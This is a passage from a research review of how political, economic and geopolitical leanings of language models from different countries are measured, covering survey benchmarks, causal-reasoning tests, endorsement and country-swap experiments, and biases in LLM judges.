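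The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question (42%), and above 2 for 14 of them. Unreliability didn't follow size or price in a simple way. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on two for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. For comparison, the American and Chinese averages are only 0.2 units apart on the self-expression axis.

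The denominator of the 42% measures how much the models differ, so if all models gave nearly the same answer, even a little noise would produce a high ratio. A high ratio is a good reason not to rank the models, but it doesn't contradict the finding that they are all on the self-expressive side. The 42% is also for asking the question once. Averaging over 30 prompts would reduce independent wording noise by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. It wouldn't remove the effect of tone, because friendly and combative prompts both tended to push the models towards self-expression and secular values. A researcher has to choose one tone in advance and also report results for another.

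Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the 42% may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Asking models to predict a country's answers

A model can predict how Chinese people tend to answer a question without giving that answer itself. Wedgwood and colleagues separated the two by asking GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B their questions in four ways. They translated the question without mentioning a country, mentioned the user's country, asked the model to answer as someone from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much closer the model's answers were to the public's with each prompt than with the plain English question.

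| Model | Translation only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone hardly helped, and it moved Qwen's answers further from the publics' answers. Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than a persona. Since the framing changes the result this much, a study that uses personas or predictions measures how well a model can portray a public, not the model's own expressed position.

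There is little sign that models portray their home publics better than foreign models do. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested the Russian model YandexGPT-5-Lite, whose predictions for Russia improved by 0.010, compared with 0.023 to 0.081 for the four larger models. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on the question about God. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst, with a normalised distance of 0.436, or about 3.9 steps on the ten-point scale. In both studies the home model was smaller than the models it was compared with, so size may explain its poorer results.

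### Whether models keep up with national change

A model released in 2026 may also be compared with people who answered a survey in 2017, and values can shift in the meantime. Daryani and colleagues tested whether models track such shifts, using 40 countries that the WVS had surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. They asked three American models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus to predict how a country's adults would answer the ten indicators. They asked with and without naming a year, and repeated each question ten times.

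All four models placed countries fairly accurately. The average distance from a country's latest surveyed position ranged from 0.153 for Gemini to 0.238 for Qwen, on a map where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. These units are larger than Nguyen and Ahmad's, so the two sets of distances aren't directly comparable. China's position is less certain than most because it rests on 10 of the 13 components that the ten indicators produce. The Chinese survey waves didn't have enough data on the importance of God, religious faith as a quality in children, and petitions.

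The models did much worse on change:

- **Amount of change:** In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the median model movement was between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of the real one.
- **Timing:** The researchers shuffled each model's steps between survey waves to see whether the correct order fitted better. Gemini's advantage held in every version of the test, Claude's and GPT's only in some, and Qwen never had one.
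- **Reversals:** Six countries turned back on their earlier path. In 24 combinations of country and model, only four predictions turned sharply at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance.

Daryani and colleagues also report that the models lag behind the latest survey, by 4.5 years for Gemini and 7.0 for Claude. They matched each model's undated prediction to the closest survey wave. No wave can be later than the latest survey, so any matching error shows up as a lag. Picking a wave at random for each of the 36 countries in this analysis would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves, compared with 0.97 for Claude. The lag may therefore reflect imprecise matching more than outdated information.

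### Whether people answer honestly under authoritarian rule

When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict Chinese respondents' answers, it underestimated how much trust in institutions they express. *Making the List* reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents in the 2018 WVS said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. Whether GPT-5.4 misjudged Chinese opinion depends on whether those respondents answered sincerely or engaged in what political scientists call preference falsification, which means expressing support in public while privately disagreeing.

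A list experiment is one way to measure opinions that people may hide in surveys. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the president. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.2, the difference implies that about 70% agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having revealed an opinion.

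*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments to estimate support for Vladimir Putin in Russia at about 80% in early 2015, within 10 percentage points of the answers to direct questions. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues) reports list estimates 10 to 20 points below opinion polls between late 2020 and mid-2022, but placebo experiments suggested that the method itself was lowering the estimates. The true amount of falsification is therefore unclear. For China, list experiments have produced estimates of exaggeration ranging from zero to more than 25 points.

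*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) studies people who decline to answer survey questions. Its index is the share of missing answers to three WVS questions about the government, democracy and human rights, minus the share for three harmless questions. The index averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. Most authoritarian countries had normal values, which suggests that their citizens don't find the questions especially dangerous. China was an exception, with some of the highest values in its 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys. The index can't detect people who answer and lie, and the harshest governments don't allow such surveys.

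*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) concludes from recent research that falsification may be more limited than scholars commonly assume, and that direct questions sometimes work better than list experiments. This conclusion relies partly on Shen and Truex's study, so it is less reassuring for China than for most other authoritarian countries.

If survey respondents falsify their answers to a plausible degree, that could change which public a model resembles. Suppose a model expresses trust in government in 60% of its answers and 35% of Americans do. With the Chinese figure at 94.6%, the model is 25 points from the Americans and 34.6 from the Chinese. If more than about 10 points of the Chinese figure is exaggeration, the model is closer to the Chinese. The usual scoring also drops missing answers, so people who censor themselves by not answering disappear from the benchmark.

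The WVS is still a sound record of what people tell an interviewer, the human counterpart to a model's expressed position. This problem also affects Haslett and colleagues' results less, since admitting a view on divorce or casual sex is less politically risky than criticising the government. Researchers should report results for questions about the state separately and recalculate them with official support 10 and 25 points lower. If this changes which public is nearest to the model, the survey data can't establish which one the model resembles.

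## Measuring views on markets, ownership and redistribution

One model can support both high taxes on the rich and private ownership of industry, while another supports state-owned industry and large differences in pay. A single economic score, such as the one on the Political Compass, averages these answers and can place both models near the centre, next to a third with no firm view on ownership or redistribution.

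The economic meaning of "left" also depends on the country. In the United States, people who want the government to own more companies are usually on the left. But Charles de Gaulle, a conservative nationalist, led the French government that nationalised Renault and the largest banks in 1945. In China, state ownership is part of the established order, so people who defend it are left-wing by Western economic standards but conservative in that they want to keep things as they are. A Russian nationalist may want state control of oil and gas to strengthen the country, without wanting equal incomes.

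### Four survey questions

The WVS has four questions that keep these views apart. Each one presents two opposing statements, and respondents pick a number from 1 (full agreement with the first) to 10 (full agreement with the second). The World Values Survey master questionnaire for 2017–21 has this wording:

| Question | Statement at 1 | Left-wing end in most Western countries | Statement at 10 |
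|---|---|---|---|
| Q106 | "Incomes should be made more equal" | 1 | "There should be greater incentives for individual effort" |
| Q107 | "Private ownership of business and industry should be increased" | 10 | "Government ownership of business and industry should be increased" |
| Q108 | "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for" | 1 | "People should take more responsibility to provide for themselves" |
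| Q109 | "Competition is good" | 10 | "Competition is harmful" |

The left-wing end of the scale is 1 for two questions and 10 for the other two, so a model that always gives low numbers won't look consistently left-wing or right-wing.

The wording of the income question has changed. In an older version in the IHSN survey catalogue, the statement at 10 on the scale begins "We need larger income differences". People can want rewards for effort without wanting larger income differences, so researchers should give models the wording the public saw.

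The first three questions ask about change, which makes answers from different economic systems hard to compare. Suppose state companies produce 5% of output in one country and 40% in another, and a person in each country thinks 20% would be ideal. The first person wants more state ownership and the second wants less, even though they agree on the ideal level. A model asked in English, with no country named, has no obvious current level to measure change from. Researchers should name a country, or ask what share of an industry the state should own.

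### How Americans, Chinese and Russians answer

The American and Chinese averages below are calculated from unweighted answer counts in World Values Survey (2024) for the United States and World Values Survey (2023) for China. The Russian averages are weighted and come from tables that combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study (WVS/EVS).

| A higher number means more support for | Americans, 2017 | Chinese, 2018 | Russians, 2017 |
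|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives over equal incomes | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Government over private ownership | 3.7 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Self-reliance over government responsibility | 5.6 | 4.6 (2012–13) | 4.9 |
| The view that competition is harmful | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Americans are furthest left on incomes and Russians furthest right, but the order is reversed on ownership. If we turn the scales so that 10 is always the right-wing end and average the income, ownership and competition questions, Americans score 6.7, Chinese 6.1 and Russians 5.9. Americans are therefore only 0.8 points to the right of Russians on average, although they are 1.4 points to the left on incomes and 2.6 points to the right on ownership.

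These averages don't show how many individual Russians combine the two views. About 58% answered 6 or higher on incomes and 51% did on ownership, so at least 8% did on both. The Russian tables label the far end of the income question "Larger income differences", so Russian interviewers may have used the older wording. If so, the newer, milder wording would probably have moved the Russian average further from equality.

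The survey benchmark is uncertain by as much as a point on some questions. On government responsibility, Russian answers average 4.4 in the World Values Survey alone but 4.9 when combined with the European Values Study, which implies that the latter found about 5.4 in Russia during the same two months. The benchmark also depends on the year of the survey. The World Values Survey (2021) gives a Chinese average of 4.64 for 2012–13, which differs by 0.9 points from the American average for 2017 but by 1.7 points from the survey's American average for 2011, 6.37.

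Missing answers, which the usual scoring drops, are also more common in some countries than others. In the World Values Survey, 9.8% of Russians said they didn't know what they thought about ownership, compared with almost no Americans.

### The missing model results

No study appears to report models' answers to these four questions by the models' country of origin. Haslett and colleagues used only ethical questions. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four main models about economic fairness and work, but only one of those models was Chinese. The World Values Survey (2023) variable list for China includes all four questions, so the Chinese public's answers are available.

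Anyone who runs this comparison should first check how a model without opinions would score. On the three questions with recent data for all three countries, a model that always answers 5 is closest to the Chinese public, and one that always answers 6 is closest to the Russian public. This holds whether the researcher compares averages or uses the Wasserstein distance. A slight preference for one middle number over the other could therefore look like a national worldview.

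The WVS variable list for China lacks question 240, which asks people to place themselves between left and right, so the survey can't show which economic views Chinese respondents associate with "left". Describing a model as "in favour of government ownership" is therefore safer than describing it as "economically left-wing".

### Normative and causal questions

The four survey questions are normative, meaning they ask what would be good or ought to happen. "Should the state own banks?" is also normative. "Does state ownership lower lending?" is a causal question, and research can support or contradict an answer, at least for a particular country and period.

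People who agree on the causal question can still disagree on the normative one. One person may think state-owned banks lend less but still want them, because she cares more about where the money goes. Another may think they lend more but oppose them, because taxpayers cover the losses.

A researcher who asks only normative questions can't tell whether two models differ in their priorities or in what they treat as fact. Answers to causal questions are also ambiguous on their own, because a model that says a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment may be expressing a political lean or correctly reporting the evidence for the case in question.

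### How models predict economic effects

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on causal questions where economic ideologies predict different answers. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome and the direction of the effect, with a paragraph about the setting. The model is given everything except the direction, and predicts whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the published result.

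To find the contested cases, the researchers asked four models (GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok) what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect, without showing the models the result. They counted a case as contested if the majority answers for the two perspectives differed. For example, the market view predicts that a rise in the minimum wage will reduce hiring, while the intervention view predicts that employment will hold up.

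This produced 1,056 contested cases. The published result matched the intervention view in 507, the market view in 371 and neither in 178.

Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications. One accepted 93.6% of them and the other 98.4%. They agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but two people accepting classifications at those rates would agree about 92% of the time by chance. The professors also saw the models' classification before judging it. The check shows that the labels are plausible, but not that economists would have produced the same labels independently.

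Lee and colleagues report two measures of direction:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the intervention view is right − accuracy when the market view is right

directional bias = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards the market) / all errors

Averaged over the 20 models, accuracy was 70.3% when the intervention view was right and 59.8% when the market view was right, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. Seventeen models were more accurate when the intervention view was right. The gap was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and welfare (14.7) and nearly absent in trade (1.0), though the trade result rests on only 38 cases. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. Directional bias averaged +2.3 for the closed models and +7.3 for the open ones, so the errors also leaned slightly towards intervention.

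### How much of the gap is ideological

Models could produce the whole average gap simply by guessing in line with the published record. Suppose a model knows the answer in a share *k* of the cases and guesses in the rest, choosing the intervention side with probability *g*. Its accuracy is then

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *g* when the intervention view is right

*k* + (1 − *k*) × (1 − *g*) when the market view is right

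The intervention view was correct in 57.7% of the 878 cases where one of the two views was correct. If *g* is also 57.7% and *k* is 30%, the formulas give accuracies of 70.4% and 59.6%, which almost exactly match the observed averages. The model would make about 150 errors in each direction, so its directional bias would be 0.

This simple account leaves out predictions of absent or mixed effects, but another result supports it. Among the models' predictions that took one of the two sides, 59.5% favored intervention, only 1.8 points more than among the published findings. The directional bias scores therefore measure the models' extra lean toward intervention better than the accuracy gap does, and these scores are small for most models.

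Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the market cases were harder. When they matched 352 cases on each side by subject and difficulty, the gap fell only to 9.5 points. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, although the difficulty ratings came from GPT-5 mini, one of the 20 models in the test. Matching doesn't rule out guessing from the published record, because a model would guess the same way on matched cases.

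Whether the habit counts as bias depends on whether published findings fairly represent the true effects of policies. If they do, leaning on them when unsure is sensible. If journals select certain questions or results, which Lee and colleagues consider possible, the models may have learned the same skew. Either way, users get a wrong answer about 40% of the time when the market view is right and 30% when the intervention view is right. They may not notice the error, because a causal answer looks like a summary of evidence.

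### Chinese and American models

The study's three Chinese models are all versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and the other 17 models are American. The table shows all three Chinese models and some of the American ones.

| Model | Origin | Accuracy when intervention view is right | Accuracy when market view is right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | China | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.2 |
| Qwen 3-14B | China | 67.7% | 51.2% | +16.5 |
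| Qwen 3-32B | China | 72.2% | 57.1% | +15.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | United States | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

The average gap is 17.3 points for the Chinese models and about 9 for the American ones. This is not good evidence that a model's origin affects its gap, because the Chinese models all come from one lab and are fairly small, while the American group includes much stronger models. Three American models have larger gaps than Qwen 3-32B. The guessing formula also predicts smaller gaps for models that know more answers, as Gemini 3 Flash's results suggest.

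The gap was already 9.9 points for the base version of Qwen's 8B model and 11.5 for the 14B one, and it grew to 20.3 and 16.4 after post-training. Both models therefore leaned more towards intervention after post-training, but without a similar comparison for American models, we can't tell whether this shift is specific to Chinese developers.

### Pairing the questions

A fair comparison between countries would ask both kinds of question about the same policy. It should also include a third question that states the effect and asks for a judgement. For bank ownership, the set could look like this:

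| Type | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Should the state own the country's largest banks? | Compare with other models and with the public; there is no correct answer |
| Causal | After the government in this case took over several banks, did lending to companies rise, fall or stay the same? | Compare with the published result |
| Normative, with the effect given | Suppose state-owned banks lend 10% less to companies. Should the state own the largest banks? | Compare with the first answer and with other models |

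If Chinese and American models disagree on the first question but agree on the third, they probably differ about the effects of state ownership. If they also disagree on the third, where the effect is given, they are more likely to be weighing that effect differently, though they may also be making different assumptions about effects the question doesn't mention.

The causal part needs equal numbers of findings that favour each side, from countries with different economic systems. Researchers should report each model's accuracy and how often it predicts the intervention side. On a balanced set, a model that chooses intervention 58% of the time leans 8 points towards it, whether it learned this from economics journals or from its developer.

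## Scoring what models write about leaders, states and policies

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, argues that forcing a model to pick from preset answers doesn't reflect how people typically use it. Many models also decline direct requests for an opinion but will describe a president or assess a treaty. Some researchers therefore have models write freely and then score the text. Scoring free text can reveal differences that no standard questionnaire covers, such as how a model portrays Hong Kong's opposition politicians.

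### From a description to a score

This method has four steps: choosing subjects, having the model write about them, scoring the texts, and reducing the scores to a few dimensions. Buyl and colleagues carried out all four on a large scale in a study whose title states that models reflect their creators' ideology. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study.

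Their subjects came from Pantheon, a database of notable people based on Wikipedia. They kept people who were born after 1850, were still alive in 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. They then cut the list by popularity, with a lower bar for politicians and activists than for most other occupations. This left 3,991 people, with Americans overrepresented and Africans underrepresented.

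The researchers gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, attributed it to "someone", and asked the model to choose what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". They chose this design after trying alternatives on 200 people. Asking for a moral evaluation often led to refusals, and starting a new conversation made refusals rarer.

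The ratings became scores from 0 to 1. To summarise them, the researchers had GPT-4 tag each person from the English Wikipedia summary, using 61 tags such as "Marxism" and "Environmentalism". They adapted the tags from a scheme that political scientists use for party manifestos. For each model in each language, they calculated the average score of the people with each tag, and then adjusted it:

adjusted score = *s*(*r*, *t*) − *s*(*r*) − *s*(*t*) + *s*

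Here *s*(*r*, *t*) is the average score that respondent *r*, a model in one language, gives to people with tag *t*. The other terms are the respondent's average over all tags, the tag's average over all respondents, and the overall average. The adjustment corrects for respondents that describe everyone warmly, but it also makes every result relative. Suppose model A scores Marxists 0.6 and human rights activists 0.8, while model B scores both groups 0.5. The adjusted scores for Marxists are −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B. A chart of the adjusted scores would show B as more favourable to Marxists, although A describes them more warmly.

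### What 19 models wrote about 3,991 people

The panel had six American models, four Chinese, three Russian, two French, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Each model answered in whichever of the six languages it supported, which produced 307,307 descriptions with ratings. After the researchers removed refusals, descriptions of the wrong person and unusable ratings, 257,417 remained.

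A principal component analysis of the tag scores found one large dimension, which accounts for 54.7% of the variation and runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were mostly on the progressive side, and the two models from Arab countries were at the conservative end. The second dimension accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world.

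| | Relatively favourable in this language | Models from this region |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic; Arab countries | Free-market advocates | Less favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups |
| Chinese; China | Supporters of China | Less favourable to critics of China |
| Russian; Russia | Supporters of Russia or the USSR, nationalisation and centralisation | More favourable to supporters of Russia or the USSR, nationalisation and Marxism |
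| English, French and Spanish; the West | People associated with human rights, equality, the environment and the European Union | More favourable to people associated with human rights, peace, equality and minority groups |

The language and region columns are similar partly because they overlap. The Russian models answered only in Russian and English, so Russian makes up a much larger share of their average than of the Western one. The Chinese average also depends heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. According to the paper's list of supported languages, Qwen answered in six languages and the other three Chinese models in two each, which would give Qwen half the weight. All 19 models support English, so a comparison in English alone would separate origin from language much better.

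Buyl and colleagues found the starkest contrast when they compared the four Chinese models in Chinese with the six American models in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. With so few models, chance could perfectly separate the two groups on about 1% of the people, or up to 38 names, so a difference on any single name is not good evidence. But chance would not produce a pattern with so many activists on one side and communist leaders on the other. This is strong evidence that users in the two countries read different things, and weaker evidence about the developers' influence, because the language differed as well as the developer.

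The study does not show whether such differences come from post-training or from the kind of training text that Waight and colleagues examined. Tijl De Bie, one of the study's researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) also found a large effect of language, without using a judge to rate the texts. The study had 11 models from five countries write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. Software converted each passage to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier learned to tell the model's own "for" passages from its "against" passages. The model's neutral point is where its neutral passages fall between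 those two groups.

Only 12% of the total variation in neutral points was systematic. Language and its interactions with topic accounted for 62% of that systematic part, compared with 12% for everything related to the model. The other 88% of the total came mostly from the wording of the request, so a single reply is a poor guide to a model's position. The method also can't put models on a common scale, because each model supplies its own poles.

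### Chinese models for home and abroad

Buyl and colleagues found clear differences between models from the same country. Among the American models tested in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok leaned towards national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models tested in Chinese, Qwen was relatively favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to those associated with central planning. Qwen and Wenxiaoyan were also on opposite sides in their support for the United States and Europe versus China and Russia.

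The researchers suggest that Baidu designs its model for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to compete abroad. This is plausible, but it remains a guess with only one model of each kind. The researchers also queried Wenxiaoyan through Baidu's own platform but Qwen through Together AI, an American hosting company, so any filtering on Baidu's platform would affect only Wenxiaoyan. Querying both models through Chinese platforms, and Qwen again through a foreign one, would show how much the platform matters.

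### Why a warm tone is not an ideology

GPT-4 gave Snowden eight tags, including support for human rights, support for Russia and criticism of the United States. A model that praises him for exposing surveillance therefore also scores higher on support for Russia, even if its description never mentions Russia favourably. Averaging over many people reduces this problem, but only if the tags don't regularly occur together. If most critics of the United States on the list are also communists, it's impossible to tell from the scores whether a model dislikes communism or criticism of the United States.

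Tone can also depend more on what a person did than on the model's politics. Every model rated Nicholas Winton, who rescued Jewish children before the Second World War, "very positive", but these ratings aren't evidence of the models' views on taxes. To measure a model's economic position, a researcher should ask it to assess economic policies, or score the reasons in its text separately from the tone.

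### The same policy with different backers

An endorsement experiment keeps the policy the same and changes only who supports it. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) described two harmless-sounding proposals, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. He then added one sentence naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. Four models rated each policy from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination of policy and supporter. He repeated the experiment, also asking for a short justification.

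| Model | Prompt | US | EU | China | Russia | Western average minus Chinese–Russian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | Score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 14 |
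| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 | 20 |

When the prompt asked only for a score, the three American models rated policies with Chinese or Russian support much lower, while DeepSeek showed almost no gap. When the prompt also asked for a reason, DeepSeek's gap became as large as Claude's, and the apparent support for the creator claim disappeared. That prompt asked for the score first and the justification second. If the replies kept that order, the request for reasons was enough to lower DeepSeek's scores, because the model gave them before it wrote any reasons.

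In its justifications, DeepSeek wrote that European support "adds credibility" but that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives". Some of this may be ordinary risk assessment. Claude rated the customs platform only 1 point lower with Russian than with American support, but the cyberattack system about 29 points lower. A person with no strong feelings about Russia might also hesitate to share details of cyberattacks with its government.

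Every version of the experiment gave the policy a backer, so we can't tell whether Chinese and Russian backing lowers the score or Western backing raises it. The experiment also tested only two policies, and repeating it on those two would not show whether the result holds for others. Adding a version with no backer, a version backed by a country such as Brazil, and twenty more policies would fix most of these problems.

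The same three American models were closest to Russia in the UN votes. The two results are compatible because a model can support a resolution and still express distrust of a policy when told that Russia backs it.

### Swapping the countries in a dispute

A country swap tests whether a model judges the same conduct differently depending on which country is responsible. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, used 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. Each came with a neutral description and two national viewpoints. The models answered by multiple choice, selecting one viewpoint, "both misleading" or "both equally correct". The researchers also ran versions that named the country behind each viewpoint, first correctly and then with the names swapped.

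The table shows the results for the 14 disputes between the United States and China.

| Model | American view, no names | Chinese view, no names | Both misleading, no names | Both misleading, correct names | Both misleading, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
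| GigaChat Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

The models' preferences don't follow their country of origin. Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the American view slightly more often than the Chinese one. GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American view in 64% of its answers on disputes with the Soviet Union and the Soviet view in 28%, although a Russian company in 2025 has no particular reason to defend Soviet policy.

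Swapping the names is a poor test of bias because it only works if both versions of a viewpoint are equally believable. One viewpoint defends American aid to the Greek government in the civil war of the 1940s. Changing the label falsely attributes that defence to the Soviet Union, so a model that calls it misleading is right.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by inventing events. The scenarios are set in 2028 in towns with names like "Eastville", and each has two versions that differ only in which country is the aggressor and which is the victim. Seven models classified each act under international law, rated its severity, and argued for each side. A judge model then scored the inconsistency between each model's responses to the two versions from 0 to 15. All seven models were less consistent for pairs of countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia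 and Ukraine, than for fictional or uncontested pairs.

The raw scores need a baseline, though. On a sample of the conflict scenarios, swapping the countries gave an average score of 3.78, while rewording the opening line and keeping the countries the same gave 2.54. About two thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary variation between two long answers.

The two Qwen3.5 models were much more inconsistent on conflict pairs that involved China than on other conflict pairs, by 1.63 and 2.43 points. They often rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for example by saying that the events had not happened. For MiniMax, which is also Chinese, the increase was at most 0.55 points, so the inconsistency may be a feature of Qwen more than of Chinese models in general.

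The largest swap test by number of models also found no clear effect of origin. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help in gaining power or weakening someone else's, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the other party. Both groups of models were slightly more willing overall to help weaken people from the United States and its allies than people from China and its allies. The refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so a small effect of origin could have gone undetected.

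### Judges with politics of their own

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most of these studies use a language model as the judge. That model also has an origin and a politics. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, the judge changes with every writer because each model rates its own text. Suppose two models each describe a Hong Kong activist and then score both descriptions (the numbers are invented):

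| | Scored by the American model | Scored by the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| American model's text | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chinese model's text | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Either judge would score the two texts 0.3 apart. If each model scores only its own text, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, a difference of only 0.1. If the Chinese model were a harsher judge instead of a milder one, self-rating would exaggerate the difference. Buyl and colleagues found more positive ratings in Chinese and Arabic, but their design can't show whether the descriptions were warmer or the judging was milder. They have published their data, so another team could rescore the descriptions using the same judges for every model.

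Models from different countries judge most subjects alike but can diverge sharply on a few. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked two American models, a Chinese one and a French one how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 topics. When the prompt didn't name an author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Taiwan's sovereignty was the main exception. DeepSeek's agreement was 92% with its own texts on Taiwan and 56% with Grok's.

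All four models agreed less with a text when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's scores fell most, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. It rated its agreement with one text in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the text was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. The effect on tone scores could be smaller, because these models were rating their agreement with the texts rather than the tone. Even so, it would be unwise to tell a judge which country's model wrote a text.

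Judges can agree with each other and still share a lean, which averaging their scores doesn't remove. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three American judges with different leanings, and they agreed closely (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). But when they scored sample texts from the left, right and centre, they strongly penalised the right-wing text and didn't place the balanced one in the middle.

Judge models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to nationality. Amayuelas and colleagues used three models to rate whether models had given equal help with arguments for and against a position. Gemini 3 Flash flagged unequal help in 14.1% of 2,419 pairs of responses and GPT-5.4 mini in only 2.8%, although both are American. The Canadian model Command A rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other judges did, and apparently reversed the refusal scale. The three models' ratings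 still agreed on which topics had the most unequal treatment and which side received more help.

Direct comparisons of American and Chinese judges show a similar pattern. Abboud and colleagues scored every pair with both Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. GLM's scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the 15-point scale, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93) and reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Rankings are therefore safer to report than absolute scores. Martorell and colleagues found that a DeepSeek judge and an OpenAI judge agreed on which replies were refusals with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.80 in every language. *Jury Duty* (2026), which had models judge images from different cultures, also found only a small effect of the judge's origin. None of these three studies had judges rate how favourably a text portrays the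 Chinese government, the task on which the Taiwan results suggest judges would disagree most.

### Checks on the judge

The most informative check is to have at least one judge from each country score every text, with no judge scoring its own developer's models in the main analysis. If the American and Chinese judges both find the same difference between writers, the judges' origin is unlikely to explain it. If they find differences in opposite directions, the researcher should report both results rather than average them.

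Abboud and colleagues hid the countries from the judge, Claude, by replacing names, capitals and leaders with labels such as "Country X". This lowered Claude's inconsistency scores for real conflict pairs by only 0.25 points, but had more effect on its judgements of who benefits. Among answers about China and the United States where Claude saw a favourite, it judged that 79% favoured the United States when the names were visible and 54% when they were hidden. Each figure rests on about 30 cases, and hiding the names may also remove context that a fair judge needs. Still, a claim that models favour one country should not depend on a judge that knows which country it is. The order of the texts should also be controlled for, because Claude gave the same total in both orders for only 44% of pairs.

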